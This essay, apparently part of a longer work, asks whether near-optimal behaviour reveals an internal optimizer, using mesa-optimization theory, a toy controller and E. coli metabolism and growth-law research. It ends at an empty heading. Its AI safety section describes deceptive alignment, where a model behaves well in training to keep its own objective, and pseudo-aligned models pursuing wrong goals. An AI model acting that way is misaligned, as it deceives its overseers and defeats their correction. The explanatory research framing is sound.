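# When optimal-looking behaviour does and does not imply an internal optimizer

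## Internal optimizers, heuristics and the question of evidence

To optimize is to choose the alternative that does best by some criterion. Many systems behave as if they do this when they do not. In some laboratory conditions, the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* grows at nearly the best rate its metabolism could support, although nothing in the cell compares growth rates. Its enzymes and regulatory proteins react to the molecules they encounter. The comparison happened earlier, through natural selection, as faster-growing lineages displaced slower ones over many generations and left cells whose reactions suit their surroundings. A conventional chess program can also come close to the best possible play, but it compares moves during the game. It generates candidate moves, works out what each would lead to, and keeps the one that scores best.

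The chess program is an *internal optimizer*, a system that generates or compares alternatives while it operates and selects among them by some criterion. An optimizer's *objective* is the quantity it maximizes or minimizes. As far as anyone knows, the bacterium's growth relies on *heuristics*, rules that map circumstances to responses without comparing alternatives and that work in the conditions that shaped them. Natural selection is the bacterium's *outer optimizer*, the process that shaped it beforehand. A machine's outer optimizer can be an engineer or gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a neural network's parameters a little at a time to reduce its errors.

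Internal optimizers and systems that follow heuristics can be hard to tell apart from the outside. A biologist who assumes that a cell maximizes growth may predict its behaviour very well, and so may a chess player who assumes that a program is playing to win. Behaviour that an optimization model predicts well is called *as-if optimization*, whatever process produces it. It is difficult to determine how much such behaviour reveals about a system's internal workings.

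### The bottle cap

Much of the discussion in AI safety starts from a definition by Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They define an optimizer as a system that searches through a space of possible outputs, plans, policies or the like for those that score high on an objective function explicitly represented within the system. (A *policy* is the complete mapping from what a system has observed to what it does.) Whether a system meets this definition depends on the algorithm it physically implements, and cannot be settled from its inputs and outputs alone. Hubinger and colleagues concede that nobody has a general and precise definition of "optimizer", and some critics find the requirement of search too narrow.

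The standard illustration is a bottle cap, an example from the AI safety researcher Daniel Filan. The cap makes water much more likely to stay in the bottle, since without it the water would eventually spill or evaporate, but it runs no algorithm. All the optimizing happened when its designer searched through possible designs for one that would hold water. Most image classifiers are like bottle caps in this sense. Training searches for parameters that give few errors, and the finished network just computes a label.

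Filan aimed the example at a tempting definition, on which a system optimizes for a goal if the goal is better achieved than it would be if the system did not exist or had its parts scrambled. The cap meets that condition. So does a person's liver with respect to their bank balance, since a person without a liver could not earn money, but nobody thinks that livers optimize for money. Filan's *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization* argues that the same definition also excludes real optimizers. Suppose somebody playing Go is carefully choosing moves to win, while the Go master Shin Jinseo stands unnoticed behind them, ready to take over if they play badly or die. Their side would be more likely to win without them, so the definition implies that they are not optimizing to win, which is plainly false. One reader objected that a player who cared only about their side's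 victory ought to give up the seat, so staying in it is a failure of optimization. That may be so, but the player does not know that Shin is there, and in their head they are still searching for winning moves.

### Why it matters for trained systems

In machine learning, the outer optimizer may produce an internal optimizer that nobody intended. Hubinger and colleagues call a trained model that is itself an optimizer a *mesa-optimizer*, from a Greek word they translate as "below", the opposite of *meta*. The criterion it uses is its *mesa-objective*. The outer optimizer, which they call the "base optimizer", has its own objective, such as the reward the programmers specify. A mesa-optimizer is the network itself running a certain kind of algorithm, not a smaller agent inside it.

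Training need not produce anything of the kind. Simple rules suffice for perfect play at tic-tac-toe, and a network that has learned them has no use for search. Hubinger and colleagues argue that the balance tips as situations grow more varied, and they offer a toy model. Let an environment contain N different situations, each of which calls for a completely different policy. Training can supply P bits of optimization in all, where each bit halves the set of candidate policies. It may spend some of this, f(x), on producing a model that can perform x bits of search for itself in whatever situation it meets, and it must spread the rest over all N situations. Each situation then receives

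(P − f(x))/N + x

bits, and the best x is the one that makes this sum largest. To put in some invented numbers, let P be 1,000 and let a model capable of 10 bits of search cost 400. When N is 10, tuning alone gives each situation 100 bits, while tuning plus search gives only 60 + 10 = 70. When N is 100, the figures are 10 and 16. Search wins once N passes 40.

Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that the model's assumptions are crude. Real situations overlap, and a heuristic tuned for one often helps in another. But the model offers a reason why plants might get by on simple fixed responses while humans can work out what to do in places their ancestors never saw. Training that favours short descriptions adds further pressure toward internal optimizers. A general procedure for getting through mazes takes less space to write down than a list of every turn in a long maze, so such training might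 arrive at the procedure even if it uses only one maze. A penalty on computing time instead favours heuristics worked out in advance during training.

The worry is that such a model may search for the wrong thing. Training scores the model's outputs, not its mesa-objective, so the mesa-objective only has to produce good outputs in the situations that occur in training. In one example from Hubinger and colleagues, a model is rewarded for reaching a door in training mazes where all the doors are red. "Reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same reward there. In a maze with blue doors and some red objects that are not doors, the model may reliably head for the red objects, with all the skill at mazes that it acquired in training. Such a model is *pseudo-aligned*, and the problem of getting the mesa-objective to match the training objective is called *inner alignment*. *Deep Learning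 for Physicists* (2026) still explains inner alignment in these terms and adds that next-word prediction, like training by reward, could give rise to a mesa-optimizer. In the extreme case, *deceptive alignment*, a model with its own objective understands that it is in training and behaves well so that training will not change that objective.

A heuristic tends to break outside its usual conditions, often visibly, while an optimizer may keep working well toward the wrong goal. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) draws a similar contrast for agents trained by reward. Suppose an agent trains in a game where the coin is always in the same place, and then someone moves the coin. The agent might flounder, or it might dodge every obstacle on its way to the coin's old location. The second failure could be more dangerous, because a competent agent can reach arbitrarily bad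 states.

Competent pursuit of a wrong goal is a reason to suspect an internal optimizer, but it doesn't establish that there is one. An agent that has only learned to run toward the usual spot would also look as if it were competently pursuing the wrong goal, yet it might not compare any options. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) defines the phenomenon without mentioning search. Under its definition, the model is capable of the intended task in the new conditions, but its behaviour there fits some other goal.

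Capable models also fail in ways that don't look like the pursuit of a goal. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) splits models' errors into bias, which recurs each time a model repeats a task, and variance, which changes between attempts. A model that competently pursues a wrong objective should err mostly through bias. The effect of model size on the share of variance differed between experiments, and Hägele and colleagues concluded that scale alone seems unlikely to eliminate variance. They expect accidents from erratic behaviour and consider consistent pursuit of a misaligned goal less likely. This is evidence against treating the misaligned mesa-optimizer as the typical failure, although an untypical failure could still do a great deal of damage.

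### Definitions that go by behaviour

Some researchers prefer a definition of optimization that doesn't depend on a system's internals. Alex Flint proposed the term *optimizing system* for a system that tends to move toward a small set of target configurations from anywhere in a much larger set, and keeps doing so when disturbed along the way. A ball in a valley qualifies weakly. A tree also qualifies, since it may sprout a new trunk if someone cuts it down, as does a building site together with its builders, who will rebuild a wall that a vandal removes overnight. A bottle cap does not qualify, because it can't bring back a water molecule that gets outside the bottle.

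This definition is useful to anyone who may have to interfere with a system, because it directs attention to the disturbances the system can absorb. But the tree meets it without comparing any alternatives. Flint accepts this, and thinks there is often no answer to which part of a system does the optimizing.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett's *intentional stance* is a method of predicting behaviour. In *Intentional Systems*, Dennett (1971) used the example of a person playing against a chess computer. The player could in principle predict the computer's moves from the physics of its circuits or from its program. If both are impractical, the player can work out the best move, given the rules and goals of chess, and assume that the computer will make it. In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) set out the general procedure. The predictor treats the system as a rational agent, works out what it ought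 to believe given its place in the world and what it ought to want, and predicts that it will act to get what it wants based on what it believes. Dennett held that any system whose behaviour this method predicts reliably and in quantity really does have beliefs.

The obvious objection to the intentional stance is that it can be applied to anything. We could say that a lectern stays where it is because it believes it is at the centre of the civilized world and wants above all to remain there. Dennett replied that the stance gives us no predictive power in this case, because we already knew what the lectern would do and chose the beliefs to fit. Hubinger and colleagues make much the same point about the *behavioural objective*, the objective an observer would infer from behaviour alone. Even a brick has a behavioural objective, which is to do exactly what it does, but that objective is not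 useful.

Predictive gain is therefore what matters, and *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) proposes a way to measure it. The method starts from a utility function, which scores outcomes, and constructs the policies expected of agents that pursue it at every level of competence. It then measures how much better than chance these policies predict the actual behaviour. A policy that does as badly as possible can score as high as one that does as well as possible, because the measure reflects how unlikely it is that the performance is an accident. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that no such measure can be objective, since it only captures the fit between a formal model and a system. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024) also treats descriptions in terms of goals and beliefs as an optional perspective. Dennett would have agreed that an observer is free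 to adopt the stance or not, but he would have added that whether it then predicts well is a matter of fact.

The intentional stance is most useful when the mechanism is unknown or too complicated to follow, so it is a poor guide to what the mechanism is. Dennett expected it to work wherever there is reason to assume good design, such as a history of natural selection. Its success with *E. coli* is therefore evidence about the outer optimizer. Dennett did think that versatile behaviour constrains a system's internal structure. A simple thermostat's control mechanism could just as well regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train. But a thermostat that had eyes, ears and some knowledge of geography, and had to buy its own fuel, would need a great deal of internal structure suited to heating and very little else. That seems right, but a system can have a great deal of internal structure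 without performing a search.

In an interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research, Evan Hubinger gave two reasons for defining optimizers by their internal structure rather than their behaviour. First, a model with an internal objective and a model with a bundle of heuristics can act identically throughout training and then generalize very differently. Second, the training process is biased, for instance toward simple algorithms, so estimating how likely it is to produce an optimizer requires some idea of what an optimizer looks like internally.

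### Two controllers

A small example shows how two mechanisms can agree completely and then part. A controller observes a number x, say how far a cart has drifted from its mark, and chooses a correction u between −1 and 1. The aim is to make this cost as small as possible:

(x + u)² + k·u²

The first term penalizes the drift that remains after the correction, and the second penalizes effort, weighted by k. For a given x, the derivative of their sum with respect to u is 2(x + u) + 2ku, which equals zero at u = −x/(1 + k). The sum is a parabola in u, so if that value lies outside the permitted range, the best choice is the nearer limit. For k = 1, the best choice is u = −x/2, clipped at ±1.

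We can build two controllers. The solver stores the cost formula and, for each x it receives, searches for the u that minimizes the cost. The rule stores only "u = −x/2, clipped at ±1" and evaluates it. The solver is an internal optimizer and the rule is a heuristic, but as long as k stays at 1, they choose the same u for every x, so nobody can tell from their choices which is which.

When k is raised to 2, the solver's correction becomes −x/3, while the rule does not change. At x = 1.2, the solver's correction changes from −0.6 to −0.4, for a cost of 0.96. The rule still gives −0.6, for a cost of 1.08, which is an eighth higher. This is a simple *revaluation test*: the tester changes the value of an outcome and observes whether behaviour changes before any new practice. The choice of x matters because at x = 4 both controllers apply their maximum correction before and after the change, so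 the test cannot distinguish them.

A system can pass such a test without searching. A longer rule, u = −x/(1 + k), clipped in the same way, would pass if it received k as an input, and a big enough *lookup table*, a stored list of situations and responses, could imitate the solver over any finite set of cases. The solver can also fail the test, because its answer changes only if the new k reaches its stored formula. If the true cost of effort rises while the stored k remains 1, the solver will keep answering −0.6, which minimizes an outdated cost, and it will again look exactly like the shorter rule. To tell them apart, someone would have to change the stored k directly. That would be a *causal intervention*, a change to part of a system's internal state to see whether its behaviour changes as a hypothesis predicts.

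Engineers exploit the equivalence. In model predictive control, a controller uses a model of the machine to predict the effects of its inputs, and solves an optimization problem at each time step. Bemporad and colleagues (2002), in *The explicit linear quadratic regulator for constrained systems*, developed an algorithm that solves the problem in advance for linear systems with a quadratic cost and limits on their inputs and states. The solution is a continuous, piecewise linear function, like the clipped line above but more complex, and the controller only has to evaluate it during operation. This is useful when solving the problem at every step would take too much computation. An observer who knew only how well the machine ran could not tell whether the controller was optimizing during operation or using a solution computed beforehand.

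### Two inferences

Bacteria, animals and neural networks all raise doubts about two inferences. The first is that a system that does nearly as well as possible must have an internal optimizer that compares alternatives. The clipped rule shows that this inference fails in general. It might still hold for tasks so varied that no stored rule of feasible size could handle them.

Inferring good behaviour from an internal optimizer is no safer than the reverse. The optimizer's search may be too shallow, rely on false predictions, or serve the wrong objective. Errors can even cause good behaviour. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a cleaning robot whose mesa-objective is to minimize the amount of stuff in existence, and which mistakenly believes that the dirt it cleans up stops existing. The robot cleans very well and training rewards it for that, but it stops cleaning once its model of the world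 improves.

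## Flux balance analysis: metabolism that matches a calculated optimum

To show that *E. coli* grows nearly as fast as its metabolism could support, biologists have to calculate that maximum rate. They use *flux balance analysis*, which requires a list of the reactions a cell can carry out but very little information about its enzymes. (A *flux* is the rate at which a reaction runs.) The method solves an optimization problem, and its predictions are often accurate, so it is a good case for examining whether the cell is solving the problem too.

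### From a list of reactions to a best growth rate

A toy cell takes in sugar and oxygen and can turn sugar into building material in two ways. For each unit of sugar, respiration uses 2 units of oxygen and yields 5 units of material, while fermentation needs no oxygen but yields only 1. Growth turns each unit of material into a unit of biomass. The modeller writes this as a table of numbers, the *stoichiometric matrix* S, with a row for each substance and a column for each reaction. Entries are positive for substances the reaction produces and negative for those it consumes.

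| | Sugar uptake | Oxygen uptake | Respiration | Fermentation | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sugar | 1 | 0 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Oxygen | 0 | 1 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| Building material | 0 | 0 | 5 | 1 | −1 |

The fluxes form a list v, with one rate for each column. Multiplying S by v gives the rate at which each substance accumulates. Flux balance analysis assumes a *steady state*, in which nothing accumulates or runs down, so S·v = 0. Segrè, Vitkup and Church (2002), in *Analysis of optimality in natural and perturbed metabolic networks*, justify this by the difference in timescales: concentrations in a cell settle within seconds, while gene regulation takes minutes. If v₁ is the flux through respiration and v₂ the flux through fermentation, the three rows of the toy matrix become three equations:

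sugar uptake = v₁ + v₂

oxygen uptake = 2v₁

growth = 5v₁ + v₂

The modeller then sets bounds on the fluxes. Suppose the cell can take up at most 10 units of sugar and 12 of oxygen per hour, and neither pathway can run backwards. Then v₁ + v₂ cannot exceed 10, v₁ cannot exceed 6, and neither flux can be negative.

Many combinations of fluxes still satisfy these conditions. To pick one, the modeller assumes that the cell grows as fast as it can and finds the combination that maximizes 5v₁ + v₂. The objective and all the limits are linear, so this is a *linear program*, which always has an optimum at a corner of the permitted region. The corners here are (0, 0), (6, 0), (0, 10) and (6, 4), which yield 0, 30, 10 and 34 units of biomass. The best is (6, 4), where the cell uses all the available oxygen for respiration and ferments the remaining sugar.

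The *E. coli* model that Segrè and colleagues used has 436 substances and 720 fluxes, and a Pentium III computer took about two seconds to find an optimum. The computer did all the comparing of alternatives. A cell could reach the same fluxes by a heuristic. In the toy case, the rule "respire while there is oxygen, and ferment whatever sugar is left" gives the optimum for every possible supply of sugar and oxygen, and a cell could follow it without representing growth.

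### Growth and evolution in the laboratory

In the early 2000s, bioengineers at the University of California, San Diego, tested the method on *E. coli* with acetate or succinate as its only carbon source. They varied the temperature and the amount of food, and measured how fast the cells took up food and oxygen and how fast they grew. Their model, built beforehand from the genome and the biochemical literature, predicted that cells making the best use of their metabolism would take up 1.04 extra units of oxygen for each extra unit of acetate. The measured figure was 0.91. The average error across all three measured rates was 5.8%.

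On succinate the average error was 10.7%. Cells kept to the predicted ratio of succinate to oxygen until their oxygen uptake reached a ceiling. Beyond that they took up still more succinate and excreted acetate, as the model predicted for cells short of oxygen. The toy cell does much the same when it starts to ferment. However, the model did not predict where the ceiling would be, so the researchers took it from the data.

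In these tests, "optimal" means only that a cell grows as fast as its given rates of uptake allow, so an optimal cell might still grow faster if it took up nutrients faster. The San Diego group showed this by growing cells on malate for 500 generations. The cells made the best use of their food from the start, but their growth rate still rose by 19% because they came to take up malate and oxygen faster, in proportions that remained optimal.

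On glycerol, however, the laboratory strain grew well below the calculated optimum. It had presumably never had to compete on glycerol before. The researchers kept cultures growing on it for 40 days, or about 700 generations, repeatedly moving some of the cells to fresh medium while the culture was still growing so that faster-growing lineages took over. At 30 °C the growth rate rose from 0.23 to 0.55 per hour, cutting the doubling time from about three hours to an hour and a quarter. The new rate was close to the optimum the model had predicted. A second culture reached nearly the same endpoint by a slightly different path, and neither improved over another 300 generations.

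This is good evidence for natural selection as an outer optimizer and some evidence against an internal one. A cell that searched for better ways to use its enzymes might have found the improvement within hours, since its genome already encoded the enzymes for an optimal metabolism. Instead, the improvement built up over hundreds of generations. Raghunathan and Palsson, in *Scalable method to determine mutations that occur during adaptive evolution*, looked for mutations in two of the glycerol strains and found some in the gene for a repressor, a protein that reduces the activity of genes for using glycerol. Two of the mutations altered the protein. Mutations in this gene could plausibly have caused the faster growth, but finding them does not prove that they did.

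Knowing the optimum does not reveal how cells will reach it. In later experiments, parallel cultures on glycerol or lactate converged on similar growth rates but had different patterns of gene expression. Flux balance analysis correctly predicted the growth rates that selection would produce, but it did not model the gene regulation behind them.

### Deleting a gene

Removing an enzyme is a better test of whether a cell optimizes its metabolism internally than observing a cell that has evolved under steady conditions, where selection and an internal search would lead to the same fluxes. Selection has had no chance to adapt the cell to the new loss. A cell that compared possible fluxes and chose the best should reorganize its metabolism, while one that followed fixed rules might keep its fluxes close to their old values even if a better arrangement was available.

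Suppose damage limits the toy cell's respiration to 2. The new optimum is (2, 8), where the cell ferments all the sugar it can't respire, for a yield of 18. But a cell that kept fermenting at its previous rate would end up at (2, 4), yielding only 14 and leaving 4 units of sugar unused.

Segrè and colleagues turned this second possibility into a method called *minimization of metabolic adjustment*, or MOMA. It keeps the same matrix and the same bounds, but drops the assumption that the mutant grows as fast as it can. It looks instead for the permitted fluxes that are closest to those of the intact cell, where the distance D between old fluxes w and new fluxes x is

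D = √[(w₁ − x₁)² + (w₂ − x₂)² + …]

If we count only the two pathways, (2, 4) is 4 units from the old optimum of (6, 4), while (2, 8) is about 5.7 units away, so MOMA predicts (2, 4). But MOMA normally includes every flux in the network. If we did that in the toy case, the large change in the growth flux would dominate the distance, and the nearest point would be the new optimum, (2, 8).

The two methods often agree in the full model too. Segrè and colleagues used both to calculate the growth on glucose of 47 mutants, each lacking an enzyme of central carbon metabolism. The predictions differed by less than 5% in 26 cases and by more than 50% in seven. Three of those seven mutants lacked an enzyme that *E. coli* needs in order to grow on glucose. MOMA correctly predicted that they would not grow, whereas flux balance analysis predicted that they would.

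One of the three is triosephosphate isomerase, which helps break down sugar. Without it, the best remaining arrangement sends much more sugar through a detour, the pentose phosphate pathway. The cell then still makes some serine, an amino acid it needs for growth, at a flux equal to 3% of its glucose uptake, compared with 14% in the intact cell. The arrangement closest to the old one makes little use of the detour and produces no serine. So an internal optimizer with the same reactions available could have kept the cell growing, but the real cells did not grow. This case isn't conclusive, because the model leaves out toxic intermediates and enzyme speeds, and something like these might have blocked the detour.

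Measured fluxes provide a more direct comparison. Researchers can estimate a cell's fluxes by feeding it food labelled with carbon-13, a heavy form of carbon, and tracing the label. Segrè and colleagues used such data for an intact strain and for a mutant without pyruvate kinase, another enzyme of sugar breakdown. The table shows the correlations between predicted and measured fluxes, where 1 is a perfect linear fit. The last two columns cover only the changes from the intact strain to the mutant.

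| What limited growth | Intact strain, flux balance | Mutant, flux balance | Mutant, MOMA | Changes, flux balance | Changes, MOMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glucose, low level | 0.91 | −0.06 | 0.56 | −0.36 | 0.48 |
| Glucose, higher level | 0.97 | 0.77 | 0.94 | 0.36 | 0.74 |
| Nitrogen | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.73 | 0.10 | 0.49 |

Flux balance analysis describes the intact strain well in all three conditions. For the mutant, MOMA is clearly better when glucose is limiting. When nitrogen is limiting, flux balance analysis gives a higher correlation for the mutant's fluxes, though the difference is not statistically significant, and MOMA better predicts what changed. These results come from a single mutant, but MOMA also did somewhat better on 488 genes that Church and other colleagues had earlier sorted by whether disrupting them put cells at a competitive disadvantage.

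MOMA is also an optimization method, but its success is no reason to think that cells calculate distances. A simpler explanation is that the remaining enzymes and regulators keep reacting to the molecules they meet much as they did before. *Prediction of Metabolic Flux Distribution from Gene Expression Data* describes an experiment in which Ishii and colleagues disrupted 24 genes of central metabolism in *E. coli*, one at a time. The cells' levels of messenger RNA, the working copies of genes from which cells make proteins, changed only slightly. Apparently other enzymes had enough spare capacity to make up for the loss. Feeding intact cells at different rates changed those levels appreciably, so the cells were able to adjust their gene expression.

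A cell with an internal optimizer would also fail to find the new optimum if its model of its own metabolism still included the missing enzyme, just as the solver in the previous section behaved like a fixed rule when its stored cost was out of date. Deletion experiments alone therefore cannot exclude an internal optimizer. The stronger reason to doubt one is that nobody has found anything in the cell that stores such a model or compares predicted growth rates. Finding that the cell moved straight to the new optimum would have been ambiguous too, because the rule "ferment whatever sugar is left" produces the same result in the damaged toy cell.

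Over time, selection can bring mutants to the predicted optimum, even though individual cells do not get there on their own. *Metabolic gene-deletion strains of Escherichia coli evolve to computationally predicted growth phenotypes* (2004) reports that when strains with a single metabolic gene deleted evolved in the laboratory, their growth rates rose by 87% on average. Flux balance analysis correctly predicted the final rate in 39 of the 50 strains tested. It therefore suits mutants that have had time to evolve, while MOMA suits mutants just after a deletion. *Genome-driven cell engineering review* also describes MOMA this way, along with ROOM, a related method that minimizes the number of fluxes that change, and notes that cells may behave differently over longer periods.

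Flux balance analysis can also fail when a cell has had long enough to evolve. For example, it often fails to predict *epistasis*, where the effect of deleting two genes together differs from what their separate effects would suggest. The result is in the title of one paper: *Flux balance analysis with or without molecular crowding fails to predict two thirds of experimentally observed epistasis in yeast*.

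### Which objective?

So far the objective has been growth, a natural guess for a bacterium. But a modeller can put any other objective into the same linear program, and some fit the data better.

Schuetz, Kuepfer and Sauer (2007), in *Systematic evaluation of objective functions for predicting intracellular fluxes in Escherichia coli*, tested 11 objectives, both alone and with each of eight sets of additional constraints, such as a limit on oxygen uptake. They compared the predictions from these 99 combinations with carbon-13 measurements from six growth conditions. No objective was best in all six. When cells had plenty of glucose and could respire using oxygen or nitrate, the best objective was maximising ATP per unit of flux. (ATP is the molecule that carries energy to most of a cell's processes.) When nutrients were scarce, the best objectives were maximising ATP or biomass per unit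 of glucose, and maximising ATP per unit of flux was almost useless without additional constraints.

Two other results show why it is risky to infer objectives from behaviour. In cells growing without oxygen or nitrate, all the main objectives predicted the fluxes well, partly because the cells' metabolism had so little freedom that the assumed objective hardly mattered, and partly because some of the measurements were imprecise. Additional constraints could also improve the predictions of a poor objective. With suitable limits on oxygen uptake, for example, maximizing biomass gave reasonable predictions for cells that had plenty of glucose. A good fit therefore supports the combination of an objective and a set of constraints, without showing which of them is responsible for the fit.

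Perhaps the cell's fluxes reflect several objectives at once. In *Multidimensional Optimality of Microbial Metabolism*, Schuetz, Zamboni and colleagues (2012) tested 54 objectives against 44 sets of measured fluxes from *E. coli*. Five objectives matched the fluxes in some conditions, and the researchers then tried these in pairs and in threes. For each combination they calculated the *Pareto surface*, the set of outcomes where improving one objective would worsen another. No pair accounted for all the data, but all 44 sets lay close to the surface for one group of three: maximum ATP and maximum biomass, each per unit of glucose, and minimum total flux, a proxy for economy in enzymes.

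This is less impressive than a match to a single optimum, because adding objectives makes it easier for any behaviour to count as optimal, and the researchers chose these three after comparing many others with the data. But the measured fluxes, and those of eight other species of bacteria, lay much closer to the surface than random ones did. Mutants of *Bacillus subtilis* with badly disrupted fluxes lay well below the surface, as we would expect if selection brings cells close to it.

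Even intact cells were slightly below the surface. Schuetz, Zamboni and colleagues think this is because fluxes that are ideal for one diet require large changes when the diet changes. By giving up a little efficiency, cells can stay nearer to the fluxes they will need next. To test this, the researchers examined a population that had evolved for 1,000 generations on alternating glucose and acetate and had split into two types, one of which grew slowly on glucose but switched quickly to acetate. As predicted, the fast switchers needed smaller changes in flux than their ancestors did. Selection could favour this compromise without the cells foreseeing the next diet, because it had acted on their ancestors across both diets.

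Researchers have also tried to infer objectives from fluxes. *Optimization-based framework for inferring and testing hypothesized metabolic objective functions* introduced an early method for identifying which weighted sum of fluxes the cell could be maximizing. In *Mapping the landscape of metabolic goals of a cell*, Zhao, Stettner and colleagues (2016) developed inverse flux balance analysis, which aims to describe all the objectives compatible with the measured fluxes, even when the measurements are noisy.

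Many objectives can fit the same fluxes. Suppose a biologist knows the toy cell's limits and observes the fluxes (6, 4), but does not know that respiration yields 5 units and fermentation 1. If the unknown objective is a·v₁ + b·v₂, then (6, 4) is the best choice whenever a is greater than b and b is greater than zero. Values of 5 and 1 fit, but so do 100 and 1, or 1.1 and 1. Changing the supply of sugar or oxygen would not help, because under all these objectives the best choice is always to respire as much as possible and ferment the rest. To narrow the range, the biologist would need a situation where the two pathways compete for something else, so that the best choice depends on how much more one is worth than the other.

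Protein is one candidate, since a cell that makes more of one enzyme has less room for others. Mori, Marinari and De Martino (2019), in *A yield-cost tradeoff governs Escherichia coli's decision between fermentation and respiration*, extended a model of the whole metabolism to account for the protein each pathway needs, and kept growth rate as the only objective. In the model, the fastest-growing cell respires when carbon is scarce, which uses the carbon most efficiently, and shifts to fermentation when carbon is plentiful, which wastes carbon but needs less protein. Measurements of real cells show a similar shift. The apparent change of objective between scarce and plentiful carbon may therefore reflect a single objective, growth, under a constraint that earlier models left out.

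## Bacterial growth laws: a feedback rule that is sometimes optimal

If protein is the scarce resource, a cell's growth rate depends on how it splits its protein between jobs. Two of the biggest jobs are processing food, which supplies amino acids, and running *ribosomes*, the machines that join amino acids into new protein, including the protein in new ribosomes. The split that gives the fastest growth depends on the food. *E. coli* often comes close to that split, and biologists know much of the feedback responsible, which flux balance analysis leaves out. They can disconnect the feedback and set the split themselves, so they can check directly whether any other split would make the cell grow faster.

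### The laws and the best division

Scott's *Bacterial Growth Physiology* traces the subject to 1958, when Schaechter, Maaløe and Kjeldgaard observed that the ratio of RNA to protein in bacteria depends on growth rate alone. Most of a cell's RNA is in its ribosomes, so the ratio is a good measure of ribosome content. In 2010, Scott, Terence Hwa and colleagues expressed such regularities as *growth laws*. When better food makes cells grow faster, the ribosomes' share of the cell's protein rises in a straight line with growth rate. When an antibiotic hampers the ribosomes, their share rises as growth slows. The share of enzymes that take in and break down carbon sources falls in a straight line as better food speeds up growth. The ribosome lines hold well except at slow growth. *Bridging energy and proteome allocation models allows prediction of the resource cost* notes that slow-growing cells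 have more ribosomes than a straight line predicts.

A model with two kinds of protein reproduces the laws. Let R be the ribosomes' share of all protein and P the share of the proteins that process food, and suppose that the two always add up to 0.5, with the rest reserved for other purposes. (Zhu and Dai (2019), in *Growth suppression by altered (p)ppGpp levels results from non-optimal resource allocation*, put the combined share nearer to 0.4.) The ribosomes can support growth at a rate of a·R, where a reflects how fast they work. The food-processing proteins can support b·P, where b reflects the quality of the food. Growth cannot exceed either figure. As R rises from 0 to 0.5, the first figure climbs and the second falls, so growth is fastest where they meet:

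a·R = b·(0.5 − R)

Solving this gives the best share of ribosomes and the growth rate that goes with it:

R = 0.5·b/(a + b)

growth = 0.5·a·b/(a + b)

| Condition | a (per hour) | b (per hour) | Best R | Best P | Growth (per hour) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good food | 4 | 4 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.0 |
| Poor food | 4 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.4 |
| Good food and an antibiotic | 1 | 4 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.4 |

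If only the food changes, growth equals a·R, where a is constant, so R rises in proportion to growth and P falls. If only the ribosomes' speed changes, growth equals b·(0.5 − R), so R falls as growth rises. The cell on poor food and the cell with the antibiotic grow equally fast, but the one with the antibiotic needs four times as many ribosomes. A cell therefore could not find the best division between R and P from its growth rate alone, and has to respond to whatever is limiting growth.

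### Matching supply to use

Scott, Klumpp and colleagues (2014), in *Emergence of robust growth laws from optimal regulation of ribosome synthesis*, describe how a cell can do this. Transfer RNAs carry amino acids to the ribosomes. When amino acids run short, more transfer RNAs are empty, and the cell makes ppGpp, a small signalling molecule that reduces the production of ribosomal RNA. Some ribosomal proteins then have no ribosomal RNA to bind, so they attach to their own messenger RNA and block further production of themselves. As a result, the cell makes fewer ribosomes. When amino acids accumulate, ppGpp falls and the cell makes more ribosomes, which leaves a smaller share of its protein for supplying amino acids.

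Suppose the toy cell moves from poor food to good. It starts with R = 0.1 and P = 0.4, so it can supply amino acids at a rate of 1.6 but use them at only 0.4. Amino acids build up, ppGpp falls, and ribosomes take a larger share of new protein until R reaches 0.25 and both rates are 1.0. The cell now grows as fast as the food allows, but it never measured its growth rate, and nothing in it represented how fast it would have grown with a different R.

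A cell can balance its supply and use of amino acids without growing as fast as it could. If it has too many ribosomes, they slow down for lack of amino acids, and if it has too few, it shuts off the excess supply. Growth is fastest between these extremes. Scott and colleagues calculated that almost any control that makes more ribosomes as amino acids accumulate will end up near the best division of resources, provided that ribosomes can work at full speed at amino acid levels far below those that make the cell cut back its supply. Most amino acids in *E. coli* seem to meet this condition. Their levels are typically 10 to 100 times what the carriers need, although a few, such as tryptophan and proline, are much closer to the minimum.

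Chure and Cremer (2023), in *An optimal regulation of fluxes dictates microbial growth in and out*, compared three strategies with measurements from 26 studies published over 55 years. A cell might devote a fixed share of its protein to ribosomes, keep its ribosomes working at a constant high speed, or divide its protein to grow as fast as possible. Faster-growing *E. coli* have more ribosomes, which rules out the first strategy, and their ribosomes work faster, which rules out the second. Maximizing growth accounted for both trends without fitted parameters, but ribosome content departed from the prediction at growth rates below about 0.5 per hour. Other microbes may differ, since the archaeon *Methanococcus maripaludis* seems to keep its share of ribosomes constant.

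Chure and Cremer then built a second model, in which the cell maximizes nothing and ppGpp simply tracks the ratio of empty to loaded carriers. Its predictions for steady growth were nearly the same as those of the maximizing strategy, so we cannot tell from the 26 studies whether a cell maximizes growth or follows a feedback rule that produces nearly the same result. But the feedback model also predicted how growth changes in the hours after a switch to better food and how cells adjust their proteins as glucose runs out, which a calculation of the best steady state does not predict. The earlier success of the growth laws did not depend on knowing the mechanism, as Physics Today's *Cell growth, gene expression, and their interdependence* (2011) remarked of the original model.

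Researchers can also change ppGpp levels directly. When Zhu and Dai made cells overproduce ppGpp, ribosome content fell and growth slowed. When they removed it with an enzyme from fruit flies, growth also slowed in media without amino acids, because ribosomes crowded out the proteins that process food. In the extreme case, ribosomes and their associated proteins would have made up 43% of all protein, and growth would have stopped. In a rich broth, where the cells could take in amino acids, removing ppGpp made little difference.

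The cells did not correct for the false signal, but this is weak evidence against an internal optimizer, because one that acted through ppGpp would also have failed to correct for it. A more useful result was that cells with too much ppGpp fell on almost the same line of ribosome content against growth rate as normal cells on poor food. The toy model explains why. A cell on good food could grow at 1.0, but with an R of only 0.1 it grows at 0.4, just like the well-adjusted cell on poor food. Obeying the first growth law therefore does not prove that a cell is growing as fast as it can.

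### Disconnecting the feedback

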